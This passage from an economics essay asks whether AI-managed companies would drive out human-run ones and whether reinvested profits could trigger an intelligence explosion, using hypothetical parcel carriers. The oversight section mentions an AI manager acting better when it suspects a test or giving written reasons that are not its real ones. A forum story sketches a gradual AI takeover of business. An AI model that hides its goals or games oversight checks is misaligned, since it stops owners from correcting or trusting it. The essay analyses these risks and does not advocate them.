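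AI systems do not seem to have reached that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they misunderstood one another or lost information when handing work over. Those systems are old now, but OpenAI researchers who have run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still say that productive coordination is difficult and that agents easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the work.

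This matters less to Alder than it would to a software company. Its sixty depot managers mostly work separately, so Alder could gain a lot from copying a good one even before AI agents become good at teamwork.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copying a good manager also copies the manager's faults. Suppose there is a storm warning, and a hundred depot managers must each decide whether to keep their vans off the road. Each makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, about five of them will get it wrong, and the chance that fifteen or more will is roughly one in 7,000. If the managers are identical copies with the same information, they will all make the same decision, so there is a 5 per cent chance that all hundred depots will send their vans into the storm.

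The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ. If five depots are out of action, the other ninety-five can cover for them, but the company may not survive if all hundred are.

Identical copies are also bad at checking each other. If three independent managers vote and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time. If three identical copies vote, the majority will still be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI boss had this problem when both welcomed an illegal onion contract.

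A defender of AI managers can reply that copies would see different local conditions, so their errors would not match perfectly. Shared mistakes are also easier to fix, provided the company survives them the first time. Once Alder discovers that its AI misreads storm warnings, it can correct every copy overnight, whereas a hundred human managers would each have to change their habits.

Using AI from several developers might help, though perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones.

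That warning applies strongly here because each model's error was the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome was the same for every model. Three people who knew nothing and always answered "about 50 per cent" would also have almost perfectly correlated errors. To show that three AI models provide less protection than three people, we would need human forecasters' results on the same questions.

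Shared mistakes can also spread beyond one company. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared decision rule can look like the best choice for each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. If Alder and Birch rent the same AI, the towns may lose both parcel services in the same storm. Neither carrier would lose customers to the other, so competition would do little to discourage the mistake.

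### Fast plans and slow feedback

Companies plan internally because planning is faster than discovering every mistake through the market. But a company can plan efficiently for the wrong goal. Branwen argues that companies therefore need a slower check that they can't cheat, and that in business this check is profit and, ultimately, bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is hard to learn from because it shows that something was wrong, but not which of the company's millions of decisions was to blame.

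Suppose Alder's AI tries to deliver more parcels per hour. It tells drivers not to wait at the door, and the figures improve every week. In January, several large customers don't renew their annual contracts because elderly people have been missing their deliveries. By then the AI has changed hundreds of other things, so it can't easily tell what drove the customers away. Birch's committee might have made the same mistake, but it would have made fewer other changes in the meantime.

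AI managers can reduce this problem. Alder can try a new rule in half its depots and compare them with the rest, and its AI can read every complaint. Patel also imagines a company giving more money and computing power to the departments that perform best, which would subject them to some of the discipline of a market. These methods work well for prices, because customers react within days, but less well for Alder's reputation, which may take years to change however fast its managers think.

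Patel accepts that a company that grows too large may lose touch with what its customers want, and he gives this as a reason one giant firm might not take over the whole economy. If Alder absorbed every other carrier, its customers could no longer leave for a competitor, and Alder would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong.

### How would the owners check an AI manager?

Patel writes that a company run by copies of one AI would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, because no employee would pursue a private goal. But Hadfield and Koh argue that developers can't specify everything they want from an AI, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so developers can't be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. Alder's depot managers might all be pursuing the same goal, but one that differs from what Alder's owners want.

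Patel thinks the problem between managers and shareholders would get worse, because only the managers would learn more. If Alder's AI recommended closing eight depots, the directors couldn't call a depot manager they trusted for an independent second opinion, as they could at a company run by people, because Alder's depot managers are copies of the same AI.

The owners could judge the AI by its results, as they largely do with human chief executives. Branwen thinks tying executives' pay to the share price may be the best available method, because no simple set of measures can capture what a chief executive does. But pay does not motivate an AI in the same way, and poor results may appear only after the damage is done.

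Owners would also have new ways to check a manager if it were an AI. They could give it the same decision again with one fact changed, to see whether that fact mattered. They could also have another developer's AI read everything the manager had read and written, a more complete record than any human chief executive could provide. These checks would be less useful if the AI behaved better when it suspected a test, or if its written reasons were not its real ones.

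AI can weaken oversight even when a person is still in charge. In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive who can't solve a problem may ask the board for help. Asking reveals that she is probably not very good at her job, and a strict board will replace her. Owners who want her to ask need a board friendly enough to sometimes keep her even when it could find somebody better.

A private AI adviser gives her another option, so the board has to become friendlier still to persuade her to ask. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that the board is strict enough to dismiss her is

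π = 2c(1 − h − k) / (B(1 + k)).

Here c is the effort it takes her to find a promising project, B is how much she values keeping her job, h is the chance that helping her makes the board fail at its other work, and k is the chance that the AI can solve a problem that she can't. In one of the paper's examples, c is 0.02, B is 0.048 and h is 0.4. Her chance of dismissal is then 50 per cent without AI and about 28 per cent if k is 0.2.

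The company loses value because it keeps more weak chief executives. If the AI instead makes the chief executive better at solving problems herself, the company gains overall, although its board still becomes friendlier. Giving the directors their own AI undoes only part of the effect, unless AI helps them much more than it helps her.

This is a better objection to AI advisers than to AI managers. The chief executive hides her difficulties because she is afraid of losing her job, and an AI that didn't mind being replaced would have no such reason to hide its own. If Birch's chief executive uses a private adviser while Alder's AI reports every problem to its board, the model gives Alder a slight advantage. But the model assumes that only a person can do the whole of a chief executive's job, so it can't be used to predict how well a company without a human chief executive would perform.

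### Would people and AI together do better?

An AI can be better than every individual employee and still lose to a team of them. In Imas and colleagues' example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low, so each person working alone has a competence of 1.8. The pair averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 for both skills beats either person but loses to the pair. More copies of it don't help, because they all have the same weaknesses. A new version that scores 6 for both beats the pair, even though each person is still better than the AI at one skill.

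Stadler and Reeves' year with an executive team supports the same conclusion. But having a person check an AI's decisions doesn't always improve them. Suppose a manager at Birch reviews 100 decisions by an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. She corrects 30 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its good decisions. She fixes six decisions and spoils four, so her review helps. If a better AI is right 90 per cent of the time and she reviews it equally well, she fixes three and spoils four or five, so the company would do better without her review.

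Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which the person or machine with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should decide last. They also mention a fact-checking experiment in which leaving the whole job to AI worked better than combining AI with people. Fact-checking is a favourable case for AI because somebody can usually establish the right answer, which isn't true of much of management.

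Birch's manager also doesn't have to review everything. She might know that a landlord is about to retire, or that two drivers refuse to work together, and step in only when those facts matter. People and AI together can beat AI alone if the people know something useful and can tell when to use it.

There are good reasons to think that AI could eventually manage companies better than people. We already know that a physical system can learn to run a business, because the human brain does. People who believe that humans will always manage at least as well as AI often have today's language models in mind, but other kinds of AI may follow. There is also no reason to think that the best human executives have reached the limit of what is possible. Each has one career's experience and a limited memory, while an AI could learn from thousands of companies at once. Some managerial work depends on personal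 relationships, but people can become attached to AI too, as many did to GPT-4o. However, these reasons give little guidance on whether Alder should hand over its depots this year.

A company managed by AI could beat one managed by people even if the AI is only as good as an excellent chief executive, provided it costs much less. Owners could then run as many copies as they can find computers and profitable businesses for.

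Many owners would rather make decisions themselves and ask an AI for advice. But an owner who lets AI make the decisions could have it start thousands of companies at once, and could become extremely rich even if most of them were mediocre. AI-managed companies might therefore come to outnumber companies managed by people without being better run. In the few towns that Birch knows well, an attentive owner with a good AI adviser might still run the best parcel service.

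## Do better-managed companies drive out the rest?

Suppose Alder's AI manager does make it the better parcel carrier. Birch could still survive for decades if its customers seldom compare prices and its owners accept modest profits. Economists have borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology to help estimate how long weaker companies last.

Let s be the share of the market that belongs to the adopters, meaning the companies with AI managers. Then

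d/dt ln(s / (1 − s)) = bD.

D is the adopters' advantage. For example, D is 0.1 if their costs are 10 per cent lower than everyone else's. The number b measures how strongly customers and capital respond to that advantage, including how quickly the adopters can expand. The ratio of the adopters' sales to everyone else's, s / (1 − s), grows at the compound rate bD.

If the adopters start with 1 per cent of the market, the ratio is 1 to 99. They have half the market when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, so it must grow 99-fold. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6 / bD years. That is about 92 years if bD is 0.05 a year, and about 9 years if it is 0.5.

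The same 10 per cent advantage could produce either result, because b could be 0.5 in one market and 5 in another. An online shop whose software picks the cheapest carrier for each parcel will switch to Alder on the day Alder cuts its prices. A hospital with a three-year contract and a driver it likes may not even ask for a quote. So even if Birch's directors knew exactly how much better AI managers are, they couldn't tell from that alone how long they have.

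The equation assumes that D stays constant and that no company starts or stops using an AI manager. If Birch buys an AI manager, the adopters' share jumps even though no customers have moved, and Alder loses its advantage over Birch.

### How badly managed companies survive

Markets have had a long time to eliminate badly run companies, but many remain. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, compares plants within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades. On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Output per worker varies even more, partly because some workers have better machines. Conversable Economist's *The dispersion of high and low productivity firms within an industry* (2019) quotes official American data in which an establishment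 at the 75th percentile produces about 2.4 times as much per worker as one at the 25th.

A plant that gets 1.92 times as much output as another from the same inputs has unit costs about 48 per cent lower. If b were 5, such plants would grow from 1 per cent of their industry to half of it in about two years. They don't, so either customers and capital respond much less than that, or the plants' productivity leads don't last.

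Research that Syverson surveys suggests that 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's productivity lead or deficit remains a year later, so a typical gap halves in one and a half to three years. Errors in the data make gaps seem to close faster than they do, because a plant that looks highly productive only because of a mistake in one year's figures will look ordinary the next.

Syverson also studied ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly to travel far, so builders can switch suppliers easily only where several plants are close together. In those places the average plant was more productive and the differences between plants were smaller, because the least productive ones could not stay in business. Birch, too, would be safest far from its competitors.

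Productivity gaps have many causes, including old equipment and bad locations. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured management directly in *Management as a Technology?* (2016). Interviewers asked plant managers in more than 11,000 firms across 34 countries how they tracked production, set targets and dealt with good and bad performers, and then scored the answers. Average management was better where competition was stronger, partly through selection, because well-managed firms there had grown larger. But every country still had many firms with low scores. Bloom and Van Reenen had earlier found that such firms were most common where competition was weak and where a founder's eldest son had inherited the job of running the firm.

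These are correlations, and successful firms may be able to afford better management. An experiment in India avoids this problem because it assigned consulting help at random. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the results after nine years. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 cotton-weaving firms. Starting in 2008, consultants spent five months helping the treated plants with basic practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock, while the control plants received only a short diagnosis. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

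Before the consultants came, these firms had survived for years without practices that paid for themselves quickly. Many owners had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would help. Better-run competitors had not driven these firms out because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family to run a plant, so the number of sons and brothers in the family limited how far a well-managed firm could grow.

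When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices but still performed better than the control plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab, they had cut their staff by a quarter, and looms per employee had risen by 26.7 per cent. The practices had spread widely to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to rival firms in the study, which had neither adapted nor failed within nine years.

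The two most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that the directors had too little time. AI managers might do better on both counts, because they don't resign and an owner can copy a trusted one instead of depending on relatives to fill management jobs. If a shortage of trusted managers limits the growth of good companies, AI could raise b as well as D, and selection would work faster than evidence from human-run firms suggests.

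### How much progress comes from selection?

Economists can divide an industry's productivity growth into the parts that come from existing plants improving, from better plants winning business from worse ones, and from new plants replacing those that close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) did this for American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Just under half of the growth came from plants that improved while keeping the same share of the market. About a quarter came from new plants that were more productive than the ones that closed. Most of the remainder came from plants that improved and gained market share at the same time, so it is hard to assign to either cause.

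By contrast, the same researchers found that virtually all the growth in output per worker in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores replacing much less productive ones. Many of the new stores belonged to large national chains, and many of those that closed were independent.

The retail study is the best historical evidence for the selection step. Retail chains can copy a store, whereas weaving firms that trusted only relatives could not easily open another well-run plant. If AI makes good management as easy to copy as a store layout, more industries may resemble retailing. Still, Alder would need years to build depots, as the chains did to build their stores.

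### What companies report about AI

No survey counts the companies that AI manages, so the nearest evidence is on how many companies use AI at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the share was 25.0 per cent by December 2026, and that 28.2 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

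Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

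The surveys differ partly because they count different things. The Census Bureau includes very many tiny businesses and counts a bakery with three employees as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the start of the year, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Two-thirds of those firms used AI only to help people with their tasks.

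A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the annual reports of America's largest listed companies from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5, and about two-thirds of those were technology companies. Even a score of 5 doesn't mean AI makes the managers' decisions.

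AI use is nevertheless spreading fast. If we put a rise from 18 to 25 per cent in about a year into the selection equation, we get a bD of roughly 0.4, close to the fast case. But the companies that used AI in January did not take the others' customers nearly that fast. The others started using AI too, and for AI in general, companies currently adapt far more often than they fail.

The use of AI has spread faster than its effects on profit. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38 to 44 per cent in a year, but the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was 37 per cent, about the same as a year earlier. Only 6 per cent said that AI accounted for at least 5 per cent of operating profit and had brought "significant" value, also unchanged. Meanwhile, 80 per cent said AI made them personally more productive. They may be spending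 some of the time they save on work that customers don't pay for, or they may be overestimating how much time they save.

Yotzov and colleagues found that 89 per cent of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. Such forecasts can be too low or too high. AI adoption among American businesses was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent of the 2026 respondents reported that it had.

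Executives may also overestimate the gains they have already made. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent that year. The gain calculated from their answers about revenue and staff numbers was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, depending on the industry. The difference may reflect wishful thinking, or improvements in quality that customers haven't yet paid for.

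Some evidence suggests that companies adopting AI get worse before they get better. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, known as a J-curve, in the profit margins of large companies as they moved towards deep use of AI. They found no link between AI and revenue per employee, however, and do not claim that AI caused the change in margins. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied manufacturers with data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity at first, as unfinished goods piled up and managers reorganised the work. Early adopters that survived this decline later grew more strongly on average.

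That proviso matters to anyone trying to learn from successful companies. If ten carriers install AI managers, four fail during the reorganisation and the other six grow by 10 per cent, anyone who studies only the survivors will find growth of 10 per cent. An owner deciding whether to adopt AI managers needs to consider the results of all ten. In the early years of a J-curve, D is negative, and selection favours Birch.

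### Do companies that invest in AI grow faster?

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that companies that invest in AI grow faster. They used the job histories of 535 million people to estimate how many AI specialists each listed American company employed. Between 2010 and 2018, a company whose share of AI specialists rose by one standard deviation more than average had about 19.5 per cent more growth in sales, 18.1 per cent more in employment and 22.3 per cent more in market value. Larger companies gained the most, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

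An extra 19.5 per cent over eight years is a little over 2 per cent a year, which is effectively a direct estimate of bD. At that rate, companies like these would need about two centuries to go from 1 per cent of a market to half of it. Companies that invested far more than one standard deviation above average might need much less time, but this estimate is still closer to the slow case than the fast one.

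Growing companies may have more money to spend on AI, in which case growth could cause AI investment rather than result from it. Babina and colleagues found that the companies that invested had not been growing faster beforehand, and that the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. They also looked at where companies recruited. Some had long hired graduates from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, so they could find specialists more easily when AI became commercially useful. These companies invested more in AI and also grew more. This test would mislead if such universities helped companies in some other way, but the result held when the researchers allowed for the universities' general ranking and their strength in computer science.

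Most of the growth came from new products. A better manager would be expected mainly to make a company better at what it already does, but the researchers found no increase in sales per worker, so AI was not having that effect.

More recent data look better for AI. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found productivity gains from 2018 to 2024. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that each standard deviation of extra growth in a company's share of AI workers was associated with 7.5 percentage points more productivity growth over the six years, or roughly one point a year.

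In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI, which they define to include big data analytics, raised output per worker by 4 per cent. They used the adoption rate of similar American firms in place of each European firm's own decision, because a European firm's good year can't have caused American firms to buy AI. But anything that made AI attractive on both sides of the Atlantic and also raised output per worker directly could still distort the result. The gain arose because workers had more equipment and software, which companies have to pay for, so the cost advantage is smaller than 4 per cent. Even with a 4 per cent advantage, adopters would need 23 years to go from 1 per cent of a market to half if b is 5, and 230 years if b is 0.5.

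French evidence is less favourable to AI. Calvino and Fontanelli found that AI users are more productive largely because productive firms choose to use AI, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The exception was firms that developed their own AI. Similarly, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that American listed companies that bought the business version of ChatGPT tended to have already invested more per employee in organisation, research and software. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) found that average productivity gains from AI in one small open economy were small, late and short-lived, although firms that used AI to automate workflows or assist with decisions had larger and more lasting gains.

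Investing in AI probably makes companies grow somewhat faster, and the effect seems to be getting stronger. Most of the data predate the best current systems, so the advantage today may be larger than measured. But it would have to be many times larger for selection to transform an industry within a decade.

### If everyone can rent the same manager

Suppose two carriers, Alder and Birch, each spend $8 to deliver a parcel and charge $9. Alder rents an AI manager that cuts its cost to $7. It can now earn $2 a parcel at the old price, or lower its price and take Birch's customers. If Birch then rents the same AI, Alder loses its cost advantage, and the carriers can undercut each other until the price reaches about $8. Each is then back to earning about $1 a parcel, and customers save about $1 on every delivery.

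Most companies may end up renting AI. In a revised version of their survey of financial executives, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues conclude that adopting AI "mostly involves renting intangible capital". Small companies in particular tend to pay for subscriptions, which their rivals can also buy right away.

The objection explains why Alder might not pull ahead, since a shared supplier reduces the adopters' lead over one another. But a shared supplier also increases the pressure on companies that don't adopt the system. If Birch refuses to rent it, Birch has to charge about $8 for a parcel that costs it $8 to deliver, and makes no profit.

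How far Alder gets depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose bD starts at 0.5, the fast case, but the advantage halves every two years as rivals catch up, about as fast as Syverson's productivity gaps close. Starting from 1 per cent of the market, the original adopters would level off at about 4 per cent. If the advantage halves only every ten years, they would reach half the market in about 15 years and end up with about 93 per cent.

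Defenders of a lasting lead can reply that Birch would still lack Alder's private data and its head start in reorganising. Babina, He and Jiang's evidence supports this. They trace the productivity gains to "organization capital", meaning durable knowledge about how to run a particular company. Workers acquire this knowledge by doing the work, so Birch cannot get it by renting Alder's AI.

McKinsey's results also fit. Among the 6 per cent of respondents who reported large profits from AI, nearly three-quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with only a quarter of the others. But the first group contains just 92 people, who judged their own success and may work for companies that were good at reorganising long before AI.

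Other findings suggest that followers can catch up. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina says that the gains are especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. If so, the company with the messiest depots, which might be Birch, may get the most from AI. Building systems in-house is also getting easier. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying some software because AI coding tools could build it in-house. That helps a company avoid depending on a supplier, but if Alder can build a system in a week, Birch can probably build it the following week.

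Renting AI may still be riskier than it looks. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a French study which found that AI use made productivity growth more erratic, mostly among firms that bought their AI instead of developing it. Two carriers with the same system could therefore have quite different results in the same year, and observers could easily mistake the luckier one for the better managed one.

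The reply is more persuasive the harder it is for companies to reorganise, so it is weakest if the AI does the hard part for them. In India, cheap and useful practices barely spread between firms in nine years, so a lead can last even when nobody protects it. But owners had to learn about those practices, and managers had to keep them up. If an AI manager already knows how to run a depot, and can reorganise Birch as well as it reorganised Alder, early experience will be worth much less. Better AI managers could therefore give Alder a larger advantage that lasts for less time.

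### A takeover without an explosion

In a story posted on an internet forum and told from the year 2041, companies gradually come under AI management. The author presents this as one possible course of events, not a prediction.

In the story, workers of the late 2020s consult AI more and more, and companies record exactly what they want from each task. Managers then redesign workflows to suit the software. By the early 2030s, specialised AI systems advise on which parts of the business to automate next, and people gradually stop checking each step. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks and don't do especially well, but they show that the idea can work. Automated management spreads rapidly over the next few years, and in the middle and late 2030s many companies that were slow to adopt it go out of business because they can't match their rivals'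 prices. By 2041 AI essentially runs a clear majority of new companies, although most countries still require human directors.

This is much slower than BCG's imaginary insurer, which hurt an established company within a morning, but fast compared with the evidence on selection. The story gives no market shares, but suppose AI-run companies had 1 per cent of sales in 2032 and half in 2041. If they had grown only by taking customers from other companies, bD would have to be about 0.5, more than twenty times the rate that Babina and colleagues' figures imply for one standard deviation of extra investment in AI.

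The story is more plausible than that suggests, because it relies only partly on selection. Most companies in it change their own management, one process at a time, and competition mainly removes those that don't. Consultants spread successful methods between companies, much as shared suppliers would. The largest companies also have the most private data about which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new firms, and they grow into conglomerates until regulators break them up.

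In the first half of the 2030s, technology in this world advances about one and a half to two times as fast as it did before. But in 2041, after AI has taken over most of the management, the narrator still wonders whether an intelligence explosion is about to begin.

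## Would the winners' profits buy ever better AI managers?

Machine-run carriers could take over the parcel business and then settle into ordinary competition. For an explosion, each improvement in Alder's management has to pay for a bigger one. A short equation shows how demanding this is. Let M be the quality of Alder's management, starting at 1, and suppose it improves at the rate

dM/dt = cM^p.

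Time, t, is in years, and c is 0.1, so M starts out growing at 10 per cent a year. The exponent p represents the returns to reinvestment. The percentage growth rate stays steady if p is 1, falls if p is lower, and keeps rising if p is higher.

| Years | M if p = 0.5 | M if p = 1 | M if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
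| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With p at 1.5, M grows without limit as year 20 approaches. But the three companies are almost identical after one year, and after five years M is 1.56, 1.65 or 1.78, a difference that a change in fuel prices could hide. Alder's directors could have several excellent years with their AI manager without knowing whether its progress would level off or accelerate without limit.

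No real company could follow the last curve to its end. In the final weeks Alder would have to make thousands of improvements a day, while its chip supplier still took months to deliver and its customers renewed their contracts once a year. There is also a limit to how much any manager can earn from a given set of vans, depots and towns, and p will fall as Alder gets close to it. A company might still follow the curve for a while, so it matters how far it gets before p falls. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that AI progress in general may speed up for a time and then peter out.

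### Who does the reinvesting?

Alder buys its AI manager from a developer. Suppose Alder spends an extra $1 million of profit on a better subscription, and the developer puts $300,000 of that into research. If the developer already spends $10 billion a year on research, Alder has raised the budget by 0.003 per cent. Other customers, including Birch, will fund almost all of the improvement in the next version, and Birch can subscribe to that version too.

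Alder could try to buy exclusive rights, but if a thousand carriers would each pay $1 million a year, the developer would want about $1 billion a year to turn the others away. Alder can keep the gains from reorganising its own depots, but each round of reorganising probably brings smaller gains than the last.

There may still be a loop in which customers earn more, spend more on AI, and get better AI in return. But it runs through the developer, and could improve management everywhere without changing any carrier's position relative to its rivals.

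AI developers are a special case because their product can help make its successor. Better AI makes parcels cheaper for Alder to deliver, but a developer whose AI improves also gets better researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this happened at one company. Its staff at first wrote all the code themselves, then pasted in short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write entire files.

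Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report Anthropic's figures for how much of its own work AI does. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

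A post on an internet forum goes further and suggests imagining that each leading developer's own AI already runs the company. Grok makes Elon Musk's decisions, and ChatGPT makes Sam Altman's. The writer suspects this is half true, because such executives must regularly ask their systems for advice. In this scenario, people finally lose control when an AI matches the mathematician John von Neumann.

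The post treats an AI that gives advice as if it were making the decisions. Masayoshi Son consults an AI, but he still decides what SoftBank buys. The post also has the AI running the company, which the loop doesn't require. If AI does the research, progress can accelerate while a human chief executive signs the leases and talks to investors. Putting an AI in charge would speed up the research further only if the chief executive's decisions were delaying it. That may happen one day, for example if the AI researchers produce more promising experiments than any person can choose between.

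### Hanson's imaginary tool company

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself beyond everyone else's control. It opens with "Fund UberTool?", a 2008 blog post in which Hanson, an economist, asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on making them better, sell a few minor patents, and keep everything important to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

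Even a tiny chance of such a prize might justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the chance was even that large. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few companies have had such a head start, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community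 of builders and users.

Hanson made a related argument in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post collected online in *Our Future*. In it, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because being better consists of many separate things, and Hanson thought the same was true of intelligence. He allowed an exception for removing something that holds back many abilities at once, as when a drug wears off.

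This is also a good objection to the equation for M, which uses a single number for every management task. Alder's management includes pricing, rotas, hiring and choosing depots, and a breakthrough in pricing won't help Alder calm an angry driver. The single number makes it look as though progress in one task carries over to the rest.

Large language models have weakened this objection, as they did the case for narrow machines, because more training improves many of their abilities at once. Hanson thought such broad improvement would be rare. Some of his forecasts have also aged badly. In 2014 he thought it might take centuries for software to rival the human brain, and in 2022 he wrote that the latest AI systems had done basically no self-improvement.

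His argument about ownership has lasted better. In the 2014 post, also in *Our Future*, he pointed out that innovators usually sell access to their improvements and use the revenue to fund the next ones. A developer that hid its best AI would give up that revenue, but if it sold the AI, its rivals could study it. In another post he listed forces that narrow a winner's lead, such as information leaks, shared technical standards, and suppliers who take part of the gains. He also listed forces that widen it, including earlier wins that make later ones easier.

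Hanson thinks AI could one day make the world economy double every few months, but he doubts that one small team could outgrow everyone else put together. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage where Hanson compares that scenario to a comic-book villain's plot and gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. One is that most economic progress does not come from basic research. When a reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his assertions, Muehlhauser agreed.

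### Yudkowsky's reply

*Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses a further reason for doubt: companies are already a kind of superintelligence, and they improve only slowly. Yudkowsky had published an answer to this sort of argument ten years earlier. He argued that farming, science and computers all helped people discover more, but nobody could use those gains to make the human brain larger or faster, as an AI could do with its own mind. If he is right, the history of companies run by people is a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve.

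He illustrates the effect of reinvestment with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came later, from radioactive decay, and the reaction could not keep going without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

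The delay between rounds can therefore matter as much as the return. Alder makes an improvement, waits for the year's accounts, agrees a budget and buys a better system. A developer can set a new model to work on research the day it is ready. Even if both got the same return from each round, the developer would complete many more.

Yudkowsky also answers Hanson's point that improvements spread. He says the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. But our ancestors' improvements in brainpower never reached the chimpanzees' gene pool, so the chimpanzees fell further behind.

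A developer's improvements are somewhere in between. Its published papers and departing employees carry ideas to rivals, while an unreleased model can stay inside the company much as a gene stays inside a species. Alder and Birch, however, are like China and Australia, because their supplier's business is moving knowledge between them. Yudkowsky's reply therefore makes a runaway AI developer more plausible but adds little to the case for a runaway parcel carrier. In a comment on Hanson's original post, he had also said he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since a company that believed in its own plan wouldn't act that way. The corporate version of the singularity argument is almost entirely about return on investment.

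### Is AI research speeding itself up?

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus searched economy-wide statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. If computing were replacing other inputs, productivity growth should have been speeding up, and capital owners' share of income should have been rising. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are now mainly of historical interest because they predate AI that can write software. They would also detect an acceleration late, since faster research inside a few companies affects national productivity only after customers use the results.

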